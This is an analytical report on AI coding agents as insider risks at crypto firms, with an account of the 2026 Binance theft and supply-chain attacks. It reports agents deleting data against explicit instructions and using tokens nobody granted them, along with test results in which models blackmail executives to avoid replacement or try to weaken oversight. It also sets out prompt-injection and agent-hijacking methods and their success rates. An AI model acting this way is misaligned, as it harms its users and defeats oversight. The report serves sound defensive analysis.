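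Two of the agents went beyond what anyone had allowed. Replit's agent acted against an explicit instruction, and the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the task. They look more like Beebe and Chang's employee who breaks a rule to get the job done than a clerk who presses the wrong button. A database account without write access would have prevented any changes, whereas an instruction to change nothing relied on the agent to comply.

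All four owners recovered because somebody still had a copy of what the agent had deleted. For DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the hosting company had the copy, and neither owner had known that it could restore the data. All four cases became public, so they cannot show how often agents make such mistakes or whether worse ones have stayed private.

### Experiments with harmful agents

Evidence about malicious agents comes almost entirely from tests. Beebe and Chang wrote in 2019 that an AI system might not become a knowing insider for many years. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known test of whether models would act as knowing insiders if circumstances pushed them to.

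The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read company email, some of it sensitive, and send messages without approval. The company then planned to replace the model with a newer one, changed direction so that the model's goal no longer fitted, or did both. In one scenario, the emails revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair, and using that information was the only evident way for the model to avoid being replaced.

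The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models could leak confidential documents to a competitor, and at least some models from every developer did so. Without either pressure, the models almost never took the harmful option. Explicit instructions against such acts made them less common but did not eliminate them. Anthropic said it knew of no comparable case in real use.

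One objection is that the researchers' scenario steered the model toward blackmail. They closed off the harmless alternatives and put a compromising secret in plain view, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply have continued the plot. Assistants in real companies rarely have to choose between blackmail and failure. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism. It compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied on striking anecdotes, had weak controls and described the animals' behavior in human terms. Pistillo and colleagues, who argue for treating AI as an insider, also accept that behavior in a contrived test does not necessarily carry over to deployment.

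Defenders of the experiment reply that a stress test is supposed to be extreme, because it is meant to find out what a system can do before anyone relies on it. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 state in its reasoning whether it was in a test or a real situation. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. If it had been playing along with an obvious exercise, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it judged to be tests. This is some evidence against the objection, but not strong evidence, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

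The blackmail rates therefore show that models could act against their employer, but not how often a coding agent would. Developers' observations of ordinary work are a better guide to that. They appear in system cards, which describe a developer's tests of a new model. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model was sometimes too eager to finish tasks when used inside the company. In one case, it lacked the login it needed to propose a code change, and instead of asking for one, it used another person's access token that it had found. In OpenAI's card from the same month, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88% on a test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 66% for GPT-5-Codex, released five months earlier. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and their rates may well differ. In some tests, models have also tried to hide their actions or weaken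 oversight.

The token in Anthropic's example resembles the one at PocketOS. In both cases the agent overstepped its permissions to complete the work, and nothing suggests it was working against its user. Such overreach is the more pressing problem for a custodian because it arises in everyday tasks, without any threat of replacement.

Even a very low rate of harmful acts matters when a firm runs many agent tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 100,000 ended in a seriously harmful act. A firm that ran a thousand tasks a week, about the number of agent-written changes Stripe was merging weekly in early 2026, would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one such act in a year. A firm that can restore its data might accept that risk, but it would be much harder to accept if the same tasks could reach a signing service.

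### An employee or a tool

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose. They reason that an insider needs authorized access and the ability to commit harmful acts, and that AI models now have both. They wrote about classified government networks, but nothing in the argument is specific to governments. They want agencies to test models before granting access, monitor them continuously, and have a procedure for withdrawing access when a model misbehaves.

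The argument is sound about harm, since deleting a database does the same damage whoever gives the command. But "indistinguishable" goes too far, because what prevents people from causing harm is very different from what prevents agents from causing it. An organization that took the comparison literally might also start to trust an agent as it would a ten-year employee. The agent's clean record would be little evidence of how it would behave after the vendor changed the underlying model.

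Amazon's account of Kiro amounts to the opposite view, that the agent is a tool and the engineer who used it is the insider. This view is practical because it keeps a person answerable for each task and directs attention to permissions, which the organization can fix, rather than to speculation about the model's goals. A company may still be legally responsible for an agent's actions, whichever view its security team takes.

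The tool view works less well when the agent does something its user neither asked for nor expected. An insider program that monitored only users would have found nothing alarming about Lemkin or Grigorev, who had no wish to destroy their own data. The view also makes it natural for an agent to inherit all its user's access, as a text editor does, even though an agent, unlike an editor, may look for another way in when a login fails.

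In practice, the two views differ most in how an agent gets its access. If the agent is a tool, an engineer who may deploy code can pass that right to it without anyone deciding that the agent should have it. Treating the agent as an insider requires someone to decide what access it needs, record the decision and assign the permissions to the agent's own account. This is safer for an organization that holds irreversible assets, and it reduces accountability only slightly, because the engineer who assigns a task can still answer for it.

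The same organization can make that decision by asking what the worst possible instructions could achieve through the agent's account, without first settling what goes on inside the model. The answer is the same whether those instructions come from the agent's own error, a harmful tendency that testing missed, or an outsider who has taken over the access, as may have happened through an engineer's laptop in the October 2026 theft from Binance. Asking the same question about Coinbase's support staff would have shown that they could not move any coins themselves but could give criminals everything needed to persuade customers to do it.

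## When an agent runs with an employee's access: the Binance theft of 2026

The harm a coding agent could do under the worst possible instructions depends on whose permissions it uses. The agent needs this delegated access to do useful work, such as opening the repository and running the tests. But anyone who manages to direct the agent can use those permissions too, including people the organization never gave any. The thieves who took $6.34 billion from Binance on October 29, 2026 went through an internal AI tool on their way to the signing service. Binance has disclosed little about what the tool did for them, and some news coverage gave it a larger role than the evidence supports.

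### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A confused deputy is a program that has authority and misuses it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's example came from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging information. One customer entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

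The access check had worked as designed. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, but nothing checked whether the customer did. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, with no way to mark which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was to have customers supply a permission with the file name, so that the compiler could put a customer's output only where that customer could write.

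Cloud services still have to guard against the same problem. Many companies let an outside service, such as one that monitors costs, read their Amazon cloud accounts. If one customer of that service names another company's account as its own, the service may fetch data that the customer isn't allowed to read. Amazon's documentation uses Hardy's term for this and recommends that the service include the requesting customer's identifier in each request, so that the other company's account can refuse the request.

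A coding agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, which took a file name through one fixed input that a programmer could have checked. An agent works from ordinary language, and its model receives the user's request, a bug report and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. The model cannot reliably identify which parts came from someone authorized to instruct it.

### Inherited permissions or a separate identity

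*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Michael Jones and colleagues, distinguishes between impersonation and delegation as ways to give a program access. Under impersonation, the program gets all the rights that a user has in some setting, and other systems can't tell the two apart. Under delegation in the standard's narrower sense, the program keeps its own identity and the record shows that it is acting for the user. A coding agent that runs under a developer's login is impersonating the developer as the standard defines it.

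Inherited permissions are convenient, and they also limit the agent to what its user could do. This prevents a user from using the agent to reach systems that are off limits to them.

A user's permissions are usually far wider than any one task requires. An engineer who deploys wallet software may need permission to do so for only an hour a week. But an agent running with that engineer's access can deploy the software the whole time it works, even if its task is to correct the documentation. If the agent had its own account, it might only be able to propose changes to the documentation. Even the worst instructions could then produce only a bad proposal, which a reviewer could reject.

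Giving an agent its own identity is safer only if that identity has narrow permissions. Companies often connect one internal assistant to many systems and let all their staff use it. If the assistant has a single account with access to everything anyone might ask about, an employee who isn't allowed to read the payroll can ask the assistant for it. The assistant is then a confused deputy, as the compiler was, and an agent that inherited the employee's permissions would have been safer. A stricter design allows an action only if both the agent's account and the account of the person asking have permission for it. An intruder who has taken over that person's computer can still use any permissions the two accounts share.

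Binance's customers face a simpler version of this choice. In August 2026 the exchange launched Agent OS, which lets AI agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. Agent OS is separate from the internal tool involved in the theft. It has no built-in limit on losses, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), so customers have to contain the risk themselves by setting limits on a subaccount. Customers who connect an agent to their main account in effect let it inherit all of their access to that account.

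### How the attackers reached the wallet team

Binance published a short statement on October 30, within hours of the theft, and a much longer account on November 3. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) follows the longer account most closely. That account concerns three engineers, two of whom worked on Binance's wallet software.

The first intrusion came in June. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that a DevOps engineer on the wallet team, who deployed and ran the team's software, wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on an advertisement in search results and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a widely used program for installing software on Apple computers. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by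 then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else was on the wallet team.

In September someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company used a genuine recruitment site to contact another Binance software engineer, who was looking for a new job. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. The engineer also met the supposed chief executive. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewers asked the engineer to download a coding assignment. The engineer did so on a work computer, and malware in the assignment replaced part of a legitimate development tool. Binance's security software did not detect it.

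Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect their staff to interview on company time and should control what a work laptop can download and run. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting work. Coding agents also run with inherited permissions most often on those laptops.

The attackers now had a foothold but apparently could not reach the money. Only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to the wallets, a person familiar with the theft told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne. This restriction applies the principle of least privilege to people, and it seems to have slowed the attackers. It also made the few engineers with access valuable targets, and the attackers had known since June who some of them were.

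On October 20 the attackers used the job seeker's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to help take control of two more computers. One belonged to the DevOps engineer from June and the other to a software engineer on the wallet team. On the DevOps engineer's computer they found a token, a digital pass that let its holder deploy containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) on Binance's live systems.

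Binance had changed this engineer's credentials only four months earlier, which would have shut out anyone who had copied the old ones. But the engineer still needed to deploy software, so the computer again held a credential that could do it, and that credential was just as useful to the next intruder. To limit the damage from a future theft, an organization also has to reduce what the new credentials can do or how long they last.

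### The evening of October 29

Between 17:15 and 19:56 on October 29, the attackers logged on to the wallet software engineer's computer. They used the token from the DevOps engineer's machine to deploy a container and ran a script against the signing service. The first transfers went out at 20:05 UTC. By 20:09, five hot wallets had sent 233.46 million XRP, and others had sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, the currencies of the Solana and Optimism networks. Greig puts this first wave at almost $400 million, about 6% of the total loss.

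An internal alert about the large transfers prompted Binance's staff to investigate. More than a billion dollars in bitcoin then left the exchange. Staff suspended withdrawals, but assets continued to leave.

Binance attributes the rest of the theft to 50 further signed transactions, which it has not fully explained. They appear to have relied on standing authorizations, which let an address keep moving assets from a wallet without a new request each time. Suspending withdrawals blocks customers' requests through the exchange but not transfers made under a standing authorization. Somebody has to revoke the authorization separately, and Binance says it lost valuable time working out how. The last unauthorized transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, three hours and 51 minutes after the first.

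A wallet that gives an address a standing authorization is also delegating access. The same difficulty can arise with an agent. Canceling its account is quick, but if the agent has already used the account to create another access token or give another program access, those permissions may remain in force. An organization that plans to rely on a quick cutoff therefore needs a list of everything the account can grant to others, and some practice in revoking those grants.

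Binance said on October 30 that it had no evidence of a leaked private key, and the November account gives no reason to doubt this. The two statements differ on a smaller point. In October, Binance mentioned only a DevOps engineer's laptop, but according to the November account, the attackers worked from a colleague's computer with a token taken from that laptop.

A token that worked only on the DevOps engineer's own machine would have prevented that combination, but it might not have prevented the theft, because the attackers also controlled that machine. Requiring a second person to approve each deployment to the wallet systems would have been a bigger obstacle. The reported account does not mention Binance requiring such approval or the attackers getting around it.

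### What the AI tool may have done

Binance has not disclosed which AI tool the attackers used, what it had permission to do, or whether they took it over or merely used it. It may have been a coding agent or an assistant that answered questions about internal documents. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which suggests that they altered or took control of the tool. But according to reporters' accounts of the timeline, they merely accessed the tool from the job seeker's computer and used it to reach the other two machines.

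Several explanations fit these facts, and each one implies a different weakness.

| What the tool may have done | What the attackers would have gained | Where the weakness would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Acted with the job seeker's own permissions | Speed or convenience, but no new access | The job seeker's permissions extended to the wallet team's machines |
| Acted with wider permissions of its own | Access that the job seeker did not have | The tool was a confused deputy |
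| Delivered something harmful after the attackers altered it | The trust that wallet engineers placed in an internal tool | The tool's own software lacked protection |
| Supplied information about colleagues or systems | Knowledge that made some other method work | The tool showed too much to too many people |

Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The rebuild is only weak evidence that the tool gave too many people too much access, because a careful company would probably rebuild any system that intruders had touched.

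The missing facts matter to other organizations deciding how to set up their own agents. If the tool was a confused deputy, giving it an identity with narrow permissions and checking who was asking might have stopped the attackers on October 20. If it ran with the job seeker's permissions, the remedy is to change those permissions, and Binance would have had the same weakness without any AI. If the attackers altered the tool, its users needed protection from it, and limiting what each user could ask it to do would have helped much less.

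### Headlines about vibe coding and AI weapons

Some of the coverage was more definite than Binance. One example is Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026). Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI model and accepting its code with little or no review. Nobody has reported that flawed AI-written code played any part in the theft. The DevOps engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, which could have happened with almost any developer software. Landymore reports in the same article that Binance caught the June infection and replaced the computer.

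The malware that led directly to the theft came from the fake job interview in September, where the engineer was completing a coding assignment for a supposed employer. The headline still has a little truth to it, because demand for AI coding tools gives attackers good bait. Many engineers are searching for these tools and are used to installing new ones quickly. The attackers also learned from the June download whom to target later.

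Other writers exaggerated the internal tool's role. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens with the attackers using the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. In the article's timeline, however, they use the tool to reach two developers' systems, then use stolen credentials to reach the signing service nine days later. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also carries a title about hackers turning Binance's internal AI "into a weapon". That description might prove fair if the tool broke into the other computers by itself, but Binance has not said that it did.

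The small news site Makhana Mornings was more careful, pointing out in *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) that Binance's account does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The known steps give little reason to think that one did. The attackers spent weeks posing as recruiters, logged on to an employee's computer and ran a prepared script. They may well have used AI to help write the malware or invent the fake company, but no published evidence shows it.

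### Could the theft have happened without the AI tool?

Thieves have carried out very similar thefts without a coding agent. The closest parallel is the 2024 theft from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which the FBI and Japan's police described that December. Someone posing as a recruiter contacted an employee of Ginco, the company that supplied DMM's wallet software, and sent a coding test that contained malware. About two months later, the attackers impersonated the employee to get into Ginco's internal communications. The FBI believes they used that access to alter a genuine payment request from DMM. The FBI and police did not mention any AI tool in their account.

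The 2020 break-in at Twitter, now X, resembles the middle of the Binance case. The attackers telephoned employees and tricked some of them into giving up their logins. Not all of these employees could use the internal tools that controlled customers' accounts, but the attackers used the logins to search Twitter's internal systems and learn which colleagues could. They deceived some of those colleagues too, then took over the accounts of several famous people and posted a bitcoin scam that earned roughly $118,000. Twitter's account tools were ordinary software, but they gave wide authority to anyone with the right employee's login.

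Thefts of this kind don't depend on an AI tool, but this one might have. The attackers had controlled the job seeker's computer since September, but they are not known to have reached the wallet team again until they used the AI tool on October 20. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, including other fake interviews, false developer tools and harmful browser extensions. If most attempts fail, a shortcut past one obstacle could decide whether an attempt succeeds. Without the tool, the attackers would have had to spend longer inside Binance, giving people there more chances to notice them.

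However, these attackers were clearly able to wait, and they had already fooled one member of the wallet team with an advertisement and might have done so again. Binance's count of 57 is also hard to interpret because the company has not explained how far each attempt got or what it counts as a single threat. The AI tool probably made the theft quicker or easier, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it was essential.

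The tool connected an ordinary engineer's computer to the computers of people who could deploy wallet software. Many shared systems can make such a connection, including the software companies use to manage employees' laptops, which intruders have abused for years. AI tools deserve particular attention because companies have a strong reason to keep giving them more access. An assistant that can reach the code, the documents and the live systems is much more useful than one that can reach only the documents, so its permissions tend to grow unless someone deliberately reduces them.

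The deployment token would have been dangerous even if Binance had never built an internal AI tool. A coding agent running under the DevOps engineer's login could probably have used it as easily as the attackers did, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it. If the engineer's laptop had held no long-lived deployment token, neither a thief nor an agent going beyond its task could have found one there.

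### Attribution, repairs and reviews

Over the weekend after the theft, the FBI and other US agencies blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group that specializes in robbing crypto companies. Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and the sister of North Korea's leader, denied it on November 2, calling the accusation "absurd" and an attempt to damage the country's image. The methods match those used in the DMM Bitcoin theft, which the FBI also attributed to TraderTraitor. That resemblance alone proves little, since other criminals can read about fake interviews and copy them. The US agencies presumably also have unpublished evidence.

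Binance says it has rebuilt the affected wallet system, replaced the devices the attackers used, and retired the stolen credentials and tokens. It says it has also tightened controls on employees' devices, extended its use of AI to detect unusual behavior, strengthened what it calls risk controls in the wallet service, and taken steps to respond faster to incidents.

Detection had already worked twice in this case, when Binance found the June infection and when an alert went off during the October transfers. The theft still succeeded because the attackers kept what they had learned in June and staff could not act on the October alert quickly enough. The changes to the wallet service and to the AI tool's access controls could matter more than better detection, since they may limit what an intruder can do before anyone notices. Binance has described these changes too briefly for outsiders to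 judge them.

Almost everything known about the attackers' path inside Binance comes from the company. Richard Teng, its chief executive, said the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach". That is fair, given how many steps the theft took, but Binance has an interest in making the attackers look formidable and its own errors look small. Greig reported that by November 3 Binance had hired a security company to check its findings and recommend further measures. That review could settle whether the AI tool had permissions that the job seeker lacked, whether one engineer's token was enough to put a new program in front of the signing service, and whether it still would be.

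## Software and text that an agent trusts

In June 2026, a Binance engineer looking for Homebrew, a program that developers use every day, installed a tampered copy. This was a supply-chain compromise, an attack that arrives through software, tools or suppliers the victim trusts. The thieves who robbed Bybit also attacked it this way, through the company that supplied its wallet software. Coding agents increase the risk because they install software, read text that outsiders wrote, and often work on a machine where a developer keeps passwords and access tokens.

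### Provenance

Modern programs consist largely of packages, pieces of code that outsiders publish for anyone to use. Two of the largest public collections are npm, for the JavaScript language, and PyPI, for Python. Packages usually depend on other packages, so a firm that installs ten may run several hundred, most of which nobody there has read.

Provenance is evidence of where code came from and who built it. In a typical scheme, the build system calculates a checksum of the package, a number that changes if even one character is altered. It then signs a statement linking that checksum to a repository, a version of the source code and the build system. Anyone who installs the package can recalculate the checksum and verify the signature. If someone with a stolen password uploads a doctored package from a laptop, the statement will be missing or won't match.

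A provenance check can't show that code is safe. An attacker who controls the build system can produce valid provenance for malware, just as a thief with signing authority can produce a valid transfer.

### Thefts through packages and updates

Ledger makes devices for storing private keys and publishes Connect Kit, a library that connects websites to their visitors' wallets. On December 14, 2023, attackers tricked a former employee and took over that person's npm account, according to Ledger's *Security Incident Report* (2023). They published malicious versions of the library, which showed visitors to sites using it requests to approve transactions that emptied their wallets. ForkLog reported that victims lost about $600,000, which Ledger promised to repay. In a post reproduced by the security company Xygeni, bitcoin security specialist Jameson Lopp listed three failures: software loaded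 the library without specifying a fixed version, no second person had to approve a release, and Ledger had not revoked the former employee's access.

In September 2025, a fake security email fooled Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most popular packages on npm. The attackers put malware into 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malware ran in website visitors' browsers and replaced the destination of crypto payments with the attackers' addresses. It also caused errors in some developers' builds, which helped expose it within hours. Published counts of the stolen coins came to less than about $1,000, but a more careful attacker with the same access could have taken much more.

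In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a small tool that more than 23,000 repositories used in their automated build systems. Many users had specified a version of the tool by its label, but the attackers could move the label to different code. The altered version copied secrets from the build systems into logs, some of which were public. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attackers had first targeted agentkit, a Coinbase project that gives AI agents access to crypto wallets. Coinbase said the attempt did no damage.

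A worm called Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm the same September, steals developers' credentials and uses them to add itself to the packages those developers maintain, so it spreads without further help from its makers. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) links the worm to TeamPCP, a criminal group that has put malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools. Australian police charged two alleged members with a combined 14 offenses in August 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The arrests may not end the problem, because the source code of the worm's third version had been online since May.

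A second wave of the worm in November 2025 led to a theft from customers of Trust Wallet, which makes a browser-based wallet. According to Trust Wallet, the worm exposed a developer's secrets, which gave the attacker the wallet's source code and a key for publishing in Google's Chrome Web Store. Trust Wallet required internal approval and a manual review before each release, but the store accepted uploads from anyone with the key. On December 24 the attacker published a tampered update directly and drained $8.5 million from 2,520 addresses, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker's server had been ready since December 8, so Trust Wallet had at least 16 days in which canceling the key would have prevented the theft.

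### What an agent adds to the exposure

Coding agents quickly do many of the things that made the Ledger and Trust Wallet thefts possible, though no agent is known to have been involved in either theft.

When a program fails because a library is missing, an agent will often install one and carry on. The custody firm Cobo warns in *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026) that developers who rely on AI often accept such installations without checking the source. In *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), 16 language models wrote 576,000 code samples, and nearly 20% of the packages they recommended did not exist. An attacker can publish malware under one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it. Those models are old now, and a current agent can look up a package before installing it, but if the attacker has already published the malware, the search would find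 that package.

Agents also sometimes leave copies of the secrets they work with. Claude Code keeps a file of commands that its user has approved, including any passwords in those commands. The security company Apiiro found 1,379 secrets in public copies of this file, according to *Credenciales de Claude Code filtradas en 1.122 repos públicos* (Maldonado, 2026).

In August 2025, attackers obtained a publishing token for Nx, a popular program for building software, and released malicious versions. The malware looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on each machine and told them to search for crypto wallets and credentials. It then posted what it had collected in public repositories under the victim's own account. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in these repositories. Some agents carried out the search but others refused, which made them fairly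 unreliable for the attackers. The agents were also a convenience rather than a necessity, since ordinary malware can search a disk too.

Attackers can also compromise the agent's own software. In October 2026, attackers tampered with the official Claude Code extension offered to users of Cursor, another programming tool. The Hacker News (2026) reported in *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* that the extension gave them lasting access to machines until a clean version replaced it. The month before, Google had warned that the rapid adoption of AI coding tools had significantly expanded supply-chain risks (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*).

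Agents could also make installing packages safer, because an agent can first read a package's code and recent changes, which few developers have time to do. A firm could require this check before every installation, though the package may contain text written to mislead the agent.

### The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which companies send requests to AI models from different developers, so it holds the keys to a company's accounts with all those developers. Attackers released malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

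In March, the attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromised copy of Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the files. Willison (2026) cites a lower count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The counts differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. Their rates are closer, at roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so neither figure is a count of victims.

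PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. According to Cobo, the attack was discovered only because a mistake in the malware froze victims' computers.

The October compromise began with an agent's access. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

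1. On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM published a file containing the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. The company removed the file and noted that it had to cancel the key, but never did.
2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service that hosts LiteLLM's code. The agents only had to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organization and gave control of every repository.
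3. The attacker used this access to collect the tokens of two engineers, then tried to get a change to the release system approved. Few people could approve such changes, and the attempt failed. The attacker then switched off the restriction with the owner's token.
4. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started it with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

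On October 21, LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version. It was on PyPI for one hour and 44 minutes, according to times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that it was downloaded about 49,000 times in that period, and that the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. The blockchain security company SlowMist advised users to stay on an earlier version, according to *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (EconoTimes, 2026). By October 26 no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach, so it is unknown whether any crypto firm had losses.

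Canceling the master key would have stopped the attack at the start, and a token limited to proposing changes would not have let the attacker take over the release system.

### Altered agent settings at crypto firms

Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (November 16, 2026), describes intrusions at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe. Fake recruiters invited employees to meetings on imitation video-call sites and persuaded them to run a supposed fix for a technical fault. This let the intruders in, and they changed Claude Code's settings in internal repositories so that starting the agent downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives outsiders continuing access. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware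 Route* (2026), the intruders also labeled access tokens as Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, to avoid notice.

The intruders first got into these firms through fake recruiters. The altered settings then gave them a way to reach other employees who opened the same repositories. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) notes that the public account does not include the victims' names or the amount stolen, and that Google only tentatively linked the campaign to a suspected North Korean group.

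Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* that the method required no software flaw. Teams share an agent's settings through the repository so that everyone works the same way, and the settings can include commands. Someone who can change the repository may therefore be able to run a program on colleagues' machines. A worm called Miasma had already exploited similar features in several coding agents and other developer tools, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*.

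Cornelißen advises firms to review changes to an agent's settings as they would review code. Since October, Anthropic's Claude Code has ignored a repository's instruction to skip permission prompts, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026). Other shared settings still apply, so the review remains necessary.

The "threshold" in Google's subtitle probably refers to a different discovery, a set of AI programs configured to find software weaknesses and exploit them without a person directing each step. Cornelißen describes it as the first observed case of attackers doing this. But EconoTimes reports that Google was describing what the programs could do as configured and had not verified that this copy had done it. Nothing connects the programs to the intrusions at crypto firms.

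### Prompt injection and its measured success rates

Prompt injection means writing text that an agent will treat as an instruction and placing it where the agent will read it. The text might be in a web page, a bug report or a package's documentation. Anyone who can file a bug report can try it, and a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss it. In July 2025, an outsider got such text into an official release of Amazon's coding extension, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that no customer resources were affected.

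Anthropic published detailed measurements in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It used an automated attacker that adapts its text after failures, and the results depended heavily on the kind of work. These are the rates with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

| Task | Added safeguards | Success rate of one attempt | Scenarios with a success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
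| Coding | No | 0% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | No | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Yes | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The coding result is very good, but it comes from the developer's own test, and a coding agent at a real firm may also browse the web or operate other programs. A public competition in 2025 had less favorable results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, and that more than 60,000 of these, or about 3%, succeeded. Most agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Both tests predate the models that firms use now, which may fail less often.

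Low attack success rates can also reflect a weak attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

A low attack success rate, even if measured accurately, may not be low enough if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. To keep it at 1% over 1,000 attempts, p would have to be about 0.001%.

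A measured success rate of zero leaves some risk too. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. Sending the same text to the same model a thousand times is closer to one attempt than to a thousand. On some tasks, nothing an attacker tries works. By the formula, a 17.8% success rate would make a success within 200 attempts almost certain, but Anthropic found a success in only 78.6% of its scenarios. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures improves the odds. A text that works may then succeed at every firm using the same model.

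A successful injection can lead directly to theft only if the agent can reach the signing service, but in that case a single success may cause an irreversible loss. Training a model to resist injection helps by lowering the chance that each attempt succeeds, but removing the agent's access to the signing service prevents direct theft however many times an attacker tries.

### How far the defenses go

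Four common defenses address different parts of the problem. Pinning means installing only a stated version of a package, preferably identified by its checksum. A waiting period keeps out any version published in the last few days. A provenance check rejects packages that did not come from the expected build system. An isolated environment without secrets leaves malware little to steal. For the cases above, a reasonable estimate of what each would have achieved is this:

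| Case | Pinning by checksum, or a three-day wait | Provenance check | Work machines without secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Connect Kit, 2023 | Would have protected users | Probably effective | No help to website visitors |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Pinning effective, waiting doubtful | Uncertain | Effective |
| Nx, 2025 | Effective | Probably effective | Effective |
| npm packages, September 2025 | Effective | Probably effective | No help to website visitors |
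| Trust Wallet update, 2025 | No help once the store had the update | Only if the store had required it | Could have kept the store key from the worm |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Effective | Probably effective | Much less to steal |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Effective | No help | Much less to steal |
| Agent settings in Google's report | No help | No help | Much less to steal |

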